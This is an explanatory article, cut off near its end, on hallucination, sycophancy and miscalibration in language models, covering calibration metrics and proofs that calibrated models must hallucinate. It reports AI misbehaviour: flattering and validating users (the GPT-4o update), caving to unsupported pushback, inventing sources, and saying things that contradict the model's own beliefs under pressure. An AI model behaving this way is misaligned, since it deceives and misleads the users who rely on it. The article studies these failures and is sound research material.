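# Hallucination, sycophancy and miscalibration in language models, and whether models can know the limits of their competence

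## What are hallucination, sycophancy and miscalibration?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People rely on these models because the models are often right, but they also fail in characteristic ways. Hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the evidence or the merits support. Miscalibration is a mismatch between the confidence attached to a model's answers and how often those answers are right. All three make it harder for users to tell good answers from bad ones, because a fabricated date or an unjustified "95% sure" looks the same as a sound one.

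### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The fragments can be odd. A model may receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, an example from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

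$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the tokens of the answer $a$.

Suppose someone asks a model what year a certain bridge opened. The true year is 1931, and the model writes years in two tokens. It gives "19" a probability of 0.98 as the first token, and after "19" it gives "34" a probability of 0.6 and "31" a probability of 0.3. So 1934 has a probability of 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and 1931 has about 0.29. Software that always takes the most likely token will answer 1934 every time. Chatbots more often draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so ten separate attempts would give 1934 about six times, 1931 about three times and some other year about once.

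The same answer can be worded in several ways ("1931", "It opened in 1931"), which divide the probability between them, so counting meanings is usually more informative than counting strings. Many current models also write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The probability of "31" then depends on the reasoning before it, so no single product of token probabilities gives the chance of the answer. Running the model many times and counting the answers still gives an estimate.

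The 0.6 is a probability about how a text continues, not about the bridge itself. Whether it also tracks the chance that the bridge opened in 1934 depends on how the developers trained the model.

### Pretraining, post-training and reward models

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For text, the task is to predict the next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce this penalty. Over enough text, this pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels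 marking statements as true or false. A base model learns facts only insofar as they help it learn what people tend to write.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and it updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

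For mathematics or code, the reward can come from a program that checks the result. Most conversation has no such checker, so developers often use a reward model instead. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The reward model, a second network, is trained on these choices to predict which answers people would prefer and give them higher scores. Its scores then replace human judgement for far more answers than people could read. Raters who cannot check a claim, or who enjoy hearing that they are right, may prefer a false answer to a true one.

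### The failures defined

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots questions including "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the replies was marked as a guess.

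Some researchers use the word hallucination for more than confident falsehoods. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest also count replies such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1934". Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things. The narrower sense is more useful because a confident falsehood gives the reader no reason to check it.

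A model that lacks an answer can also abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. That makes three possible outcomes for a factual question, and a single accuracy figure hides one of them. OpenAI's 2025 figures for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much this matters:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
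| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate overall. But of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right, compared with about 46% for the newer model.

A popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition fits disputes about facts, but it fits less well when a user shares a business plan and gets lavish praise, since the praise may contain no single false sentence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that cover both cases: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, independent reasoning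 or needed correction. The guiding question for the third condition is whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective advisor would have said something materially different. By this test, warmth is not sycophancy, and neither is changing an answer in response to new evidence.

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers still disagree about how much of this sort of behaviour counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways in which researchers define the term in order to measure it.

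A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability assigned to an answer being right, which the model may state ("I'm 90% sure") or a researcher may derive from the model's behaviour or internal activity. In a calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration describes a set of answers, so a single answer can't be miscalibrated, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

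### Truth, internal estimate and statement

In the bridge example, the user sees only one of the ten attempts, a hallucination that gives 1934 as the opening year without qualification. When the user asks for a confidence level, the model gives 95%. If it routinely gives 95% for answers of this kind and only half of them are right, it is miscalibrated.

This exchange contains three separate things: the true answer (1931), how likely the model is to give each answer (1934 in about six attempts out of ten), and what the model tells the user (1934, with 95% confidence). Any two can differ. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, base their proposal on the gap between the last two. They call a model's expression of uncertainty faithful when it matches the model's internal uncertainty, meaning how likely the model would be to give a conflicting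 answer if asked again. By this standard, "probably 1934, but I could easily be wrong" would be a faithful reply about the bridge, although 1934 is false. They would class it as a hypothesis, not a hallucination.

To compute a common faithfulness score, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) rates each sentence from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounds and for how confident the model is internally, averages the absolute differences between the two ratings, and subtracts the result from 1. A flat "1934" has a decisiveness of about 1. With an internal confidence of 0.6, it scores about 0.6, and a suitably hedged version would score close to 1. The calculation doesn't use the true year, so a faithful model can still be badly informed. If all ten attempts had produced 1934, the flat statement would have been perfectly faithful but still false.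 Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes, and they think only more knowledge can fix them.

A model that hedged every sentence would never hallucinate in the narrow sense, but it would be useless. Yona and colleagues therefore want the hedging to vary with the model's internal estimate from one answer to the next. They report that models typically sound surer than they are. But *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, by two of its estimators of internal confidence, reasoning models more often sounded less sure than they were.

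The result depends on the estimator, so the phrase "internal estimate" needs care. Such an estimate can come from repeated sampling or from the activity inside the network, and the two do not always agree. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a candidate answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling alone would suggest that the model did not know these answers. But the classifier had learned from answers labelled right or wrong, so the finding shows that the information was present in the network, not that the model could have used it.

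The bridge is a milder case, since the model gives the right year in three attempts out of ten. Kim and colleagues would call the unhedged "1934" a semantic illusion, their term for a confident error that some rephrasing or change of sampling settings corrects. If no variant they tried had produced either the right year or an admission of doubt, they would call it a confabulation. The label depends on how many variants one tries, since one more paraphrase can always turn a confabulation into an illusion. In their tests, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

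### Where the failures overlap

A hallucination is a statement that doesn't match the facts. A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often its answers are right, which can only be measured over many answers. It is sycophantic when a user's wishes or opinions sway its replies. One reply can show all three problems, and each can occur without the others.

If a model says it is "95% sure" of each of 100 answers and 95 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level, but the five wrong answers are still hallucinations if it states them as plain fact. If a model guesses that a bridge opened in 1956, gives the guess a 30% chance of being right, and is wrong, the error is consistent with good calibration, because a calibrated model should get about 70 of every 100 such guesses wrong. Miscalibration doesn't require mistakes, since a model can also be underconfident, as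 when it says "50%" for answers that are right nine times in ten.

Sycophancy appears when the user pushes back. The model has correctly named the river that the first bridge crosses. The user says it is a different river, without giving a reason, and the model apologises and agrees. If the model also invents a local history book that supports the user's version, the reply is also a hallucination.

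A model can be sycophantic even when it agrees with something true. In the earlier example, where the model flatly answered "1934", suppose the user replies only "No, it was 1931" and the model switches to 1931, which is correct. If it would have switched just as readily to 1937, its move to 1931 owed nothing to the evidence. SycEval, a test that challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, calls a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong "regressive". *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts a model as sycophantic whether it corrects itself after a valid challenge or merely gives way. The objection seems right. The final answer alone doesn't show which of the two happened, so a test has to vary the quality of the challenge as well.

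A reply can be true and still contradict the prompt. For example, if the prompt states that Google was founded in 2001, *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) classes the correct answer, "1998", as an intrinsic hallucination. An honest error also differs from deception, because the speaker takes the false statement to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws this distinction for AI systems but concedes that researchers often cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

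*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) works around that difficulty by treating the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, then comparing that belief with what the model says when pressured to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less likely to stick to them under pressure. By this measure, giving in over the river looks worse than giving the wrong year for the bridge. If the model names the right river again in a new conversation, its belief did not change, and what it told the user contradicted that belief. It is less clear whether the model lied, because the paper's definition of lying also requires an intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues build into their test scenarios and do not measure separately.

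## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

Checking a model's calibration takes two things for each answer: a confidence and a verdict on whether the answer was right. The arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

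No finite test can confirm calibration exactly, because confidence can take infinitely many values and few answers share the same one. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
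|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 55% | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The model gets 65 of the 100 right, and it is overconfident at every level. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and this model's three points all lie below it. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. The diagram shows where a model's confidence goes wrong, but, as Guo and colleagues note, it doesn't show how many answers each point represents.

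The usual one-number summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\,a_k - p_k\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_k$ is the share of the group's answers that are right and $p_k$ is the group's average confidence. The example gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.135, so the confidence is off by 13.5 percentage points on average. ECE is useful for judging whether percentages can be taken at face value, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts overall accuracy from average confidence and keeps the sign, so a positive result means that confidence is too high overall. The example gives +0.135, which matches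 its ECE because confidence is too high in all three groups. When a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, the differences can cancel to zero.

### Calibration without discrimination

A second model could get the same 65 questions right but assign 65% confidence to every answer. Its ECE would be zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a similar example, with 70% confidence throughout. A user would know how many wrong answers to expect, but not which answers to check. So calibration alone does not amount to knowing one's own competence, which requires predicting which questions one will get right.

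The missing property is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first model has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which make 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,242 of them and ties in 661, so AUROC is (1,242 + 330.5) / 2,275, or about 0.69. For the model that always says 65%, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

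AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Correcting the first model's three levels to 80%, 70% and 40% reduces its ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.69. A model can also have a perfect AUROC and be badly calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes a hypothetical model whose confidence is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one, so anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every error. AUROC is therefore the measure to use for deciding which answers to check first, but it is a poor guide to whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

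### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual estimate of the probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 95% gives about 0.27. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as the second model shows.

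The first model's Brier score is about 0.218. When answers fall into groups that share one confidence level, the score splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $a$ is overall accuracy. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a large value is bad. Resolution measures how much the accuracy at each confidence level differs from $a$, and a large value improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on $a$. For the first model the terms are 0.019, 0.0285 and 0.2275. Correcting its three confidence levels removes the reliability penalty and lowers the score to 0.199. The model that always reports 65% confidence has zero reliability and resolution terms, so it scores 0.2275.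 The first model does better than this even when overconfident, because its resolution is larger than its reliability penalty.

The uncertainty term complicates comparisons between models because each model forecasts whether its own answers are correct, whereas weather forecasters compared by Brier score all forecast the same rain. A model that guesses at random among four options, and says 25% each time, scores 0.1875, which is better than the first model's 0.218 even though the first model is right far more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, asked for a probability with each answer, and used 0.1875 as the baseline. Five models did worse than the baseline. That doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model with 65% accuracy could also do worse. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and because the uncertainty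 term can never exceed 0.25, at least 0.117 of its score must be a penalty for miscalibration.

The same test led its authors to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate. Both models had a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimal places, so the scores give little support for that ranking. Reporting the score's three terms separately would settle such questions better than reporting only the total.

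### Coverage and error

Confidence matters most when a model may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the first model answers everything, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 35%. If it answers only at 80% confidence or above, coverage drops to 70% and the error rate to 24%. If it answers only at 95% or above, coverage is 40% and the error rate is 20%. Plotting these pairs gives a curve on which a user can choose a trade-off between coverage and error. The model whose confidence is always 65% can lower its coverage only by skipping questions at random, which leaves its error rate at 35%.

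| | First model | Levels corrected | Always 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.218 | 0.199 | 0.2275 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Error rate at 40% coverage | 20% | 20% | 35% |

Correcting the confidence levels helps with choosing a point on the curve, though it doesn't change the curve itself. Plaut and colleagues score a test with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1. At that threshold, the first model would answer all 100 questions if it used its uncorrected confidence, and would score 65 − 35 = 30. The corrected levels give its least certain answers only a 40% chance of being right, so it would skip them and score 53 − 17 = 36.

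A user can also reach 36 by leaving the confidences alone and learning from graded answers to skip anything below 60%. Plaut and colleagues did this with 20 graded questions per threshold, and the models' scores improved substantially under both penalties they tried. Good discrimination makes useful abstention possible, while calibration lets a user set the threshold without a graded sample.

### How far to trust the figures

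The example has only three confidence levels, but real confidences are often spread out, and ECE depends on how a researcher groups them into bins. In a wide bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. If the 30 least certain answers in the example carried 25% confidence instead of 55%, still with 12 right, the model would be underconfident on them, and the ECE over the three levels would still be 0.135. But a single bin for all 100 answers would have an average confidence of 69.5% and an accuracy of 65%, giving an ECE of only 0.045. Very narrow bins inflate ECE. If the confidences in the original example differed slightly from one another and each answer had its own bin, every bin would be 0% or 100% right, and ECE would be about 0.36.

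Researchers limit this arbitrariness in several ways. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Neither method fully solves the problem when a model uses only a few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the three most common values made up at least 78% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When confidences cluster like this, most bins are nearly empty, and moving answers at exactly 90% from one bin to the next can change ECE. A table of accuracy at each common value is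 then more informative than ECE.

Small samples inflate ECE because chance gaps in either direction count as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model with the corrected levels of 80%, 70% and 40% would have an average ECE of about 0.06 when tested on 100 fresh questions in the same proportions. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows this effect by drawing 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from a set of 771 items. Average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items (standard deviation 0.038) to 0.240 with 500 (standard deviation 0.008). The latter standard deviation understates how much ECE would vary between independent samples, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items overlap heavily.

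A larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong questions. Calibration depends on the set of questions, and a model can be calibrated on a whole set but miscalibrated on every part of it. For example, the 40 answers at the corrected level of 80% might consist of 20 on history, all correct, and 20 on logic, of which 12 are correct. The model would be perfectly calibrated at that level overall, but underconfident about history and overconfident about logic.

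In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) found differences of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model stated its confidence after answering, its ECE was 0.08 on trivia, 0.11 on mathematics and 0.47 on logic puzzles. Machine-translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changed ECE by at most 0.045, but ECE was 0.26 on 201 questions about local events that Marathi speakers wrote from regional news. Local knowledge seems to matter more than language, though Kale cautions that the two Marathi sets differ in other ways too. The logic figure may partly reflect Kale's 450-token cap on replies, which leaves little room to work through a hard puzzle. Whatever the causes, the trivia figure would have been a poor guide to calibration on the logic puzzles or the local questions.

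All of these measures also depend on correct grading, because a confident right answer marked wrong looks just like overconfidence. Suppose a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. The model with corrected levels is perfectly calibrated, but its three groups would appear to be 74%, 66% and 42% right. Its apparent ECE would be 0.042 instead of zero, and its AUROC would fall from 0.69 to 0.65. Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors in common tests to mistakes copied from older datasets and to questions with no single best answer, among other causes.

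Random grading errors affect all methods of measuring confidence alike, but errors related to the confidence measure can change which method appears best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens with answer length. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so long answers get low confidence. Some automatic graders, which score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, also mark long answers down. Confidence then seems to predict correctness, when both the confidence and the grade partly depend on length. Under such graders, counting an answer's tokens was competitive with serious methods, but it ranked last under graders based on language models, which agreed best with people's judgements on 450 answers.

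Model-based graders also make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating, on a human-labelled sample, how often a grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, then using those rates to correct the overall score.

Wrong labels can make a system abstain more than necessary when they are used to set its threshold for abstaining. *IntroConformal* (2026) tunes an image-description system to keep its error rate below 10%. Reversing 5% of the labels used for tuning raised abstention from 25% to 53.5%, because the extra apparent errors made the system needlessly strict. *SCOPE* (2026) reports similar tests on a system for comparing answers, in which many versions answered almost nothing when 20% of labels were reversed. Both systems kept their error rates below target, but the tests covered only random labelling mistakes.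 Labels that systematically mark a model's wrong answers as correct could make the threshold too lenient.

### What post-training does to calibration

Calibration became a prominent concern in deep learning in 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were overconfident. Networks of the mid-2000s had been less accurate but typically well calibrated. On a set of images in 100 categories, a small network of an older design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 5%, while a 110-layer network had one of 16.5%. Guo and colleagues suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more certain, and this certainty carries over to new images that it gets wrong.

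Guo and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out images, before converting the scores to probabilities. This "temperature scaling" cut the large network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any of its predictions. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison that found some newer image models both accurate and well calibrated, so accurate models need not be overconfident.

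OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the probability GPT-4 gave each of four answer options against how often that option was right, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for both halves of this result. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% accurate. It could lower its pretraining penalty by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer whenever it is 70% confident. Pretraining should find such improvements, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of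 this kind remains. It assumes, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds these improvements. Post-training on preferences or rewards has a different objective, so the argument is no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family of models, a version fine-tuned only on example responses stayed better calibrated than a version then trained on preferences, which suggests that the training objective, not the assistant style, caused the overconfidence. Chain-of-thought reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, as the theory predicts, because a model cannot easily anticipate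 an answer it hasn't worked out yet. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

The effect persists in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, using the probabilities the models gave to the four answer options. Post-training and the chat format, which marks turns in a conversation, together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but they also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. Post-training accounted for about 0.13 of that 0.16 increase in ECE, and the chat format for the rest. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model.

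Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can add to the overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics and saw its average confidence rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They avoid relying on ECE because a model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE falls whenever it gets better at mathematics, even if its confidence remains uninformative. When they counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the error grew from 0.312 to 0.362. This happens because the reward, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, depends on whether the answer is right and carries no information about how sure the model should be.

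Post-training seems to damage discrimination less than calibration. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, had an average AUROC of 0.86. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. They tested no base models, however, so their results can't show how much of that information was lost.

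Outsiders cannot repeat the before-and-after comparison on the leading commercial models, because developers rarely release the base versions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results in each but no measure of calibration.

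## Why do language models hallucinate?

Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models, and this calibration is part of why they hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that fits its training text well must generate certain kinds of falsehood, even if the text contains no errors. With two co-authors, they extended the argument in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 article in *Nature*. They trace hallucinations to ordinary statistical errors in pretraining, and argue that hallucinations survive post-training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

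### From judging text to generating it

The proof starts from a task that looks easier than writing, namely judging whether a text is valid. Take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. Half the time a judge receives a valid text from the same source as the training text, and half the time it receives a random error. It has to tell which. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if the model gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

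$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err$_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the judge is wrong. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and their total probability in the source of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can fail. If it accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error appears in the judge's test with a probability of only $1/(2|E|)$, so the model generates it at least twice as often. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives them too little probability. Unless $\delta$ is large, the model still gives all the rejected texts together about as much probability as the source does. The valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$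 of this, since each has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, and the rest goes to errors.

Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday, and the training text never mentions it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A base model with no information about the date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge rejects every date, including the right one, so it is wrong half the time. If the source always names the true date, $\delta$ is zero, because no text is above the threshold. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

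A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the source, so its $\delta$ is 1.

Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If $\delta$ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by the same factor, then rescaling so that the total stayed at 1, would reduce the pretraining penalty, because $\delta$ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to that factor. Training should find such an easy improvement, and Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar argument about calibration. The resulting model names a date when asked for a birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

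### Facts that appear only once

A base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

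Singletons matter because they show how much the training text has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models don't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model could memorise every one. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further statements would concern people who don't appear at all. A model with a small $\delta$ names dates for those people about as readily as the source does, but it has no information about which dates are right. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat the right answers for these people as if they were drawn at random after training, which is legitimate because nothing in the training text depends on them.

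With $N$ training examples, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. For a singleton rate of 20%, 364 possible wrong dates and a $\delta$ of zero, the lower bound on the error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. The bound can't rise much further, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses at random for the rest, and makes errors at roughly the singleton rate.

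This fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements listing a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once) rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the slope expected of perfectly calibrated models. The theory allows this because miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts miscalibration when it calculates the minimum hallucination rate.

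Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small transformer models, the type of network behind current chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. They repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the smallest model's training, which made it overconfident about those examples. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate dropped by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, a difference the theory doesn't explain. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but they are a poor guide to the hallucination rate of a current chatbot because the models were small and old and the facts formulaic.

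The assumptions are also idealised. Some make the bound conservative, because real training text contains falsehoods and users ask questions unlike those in it. The assumption that unseen facts are pure chance can make the bound too high. A person's name often hints at their nationality, though not their birthday, so a model that uses the hint will be wrong about nationality less often than the singleton rate implies.

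### Errors from poor models

Invented references to books and articles are among the most notorious hallucinations, but the singleton rate does not easily explain them. Authors want people to find their work, so most titles appear in many places and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that this rate sets only a minimum for errors, and that a model can also be poor at representing what its training text contains. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

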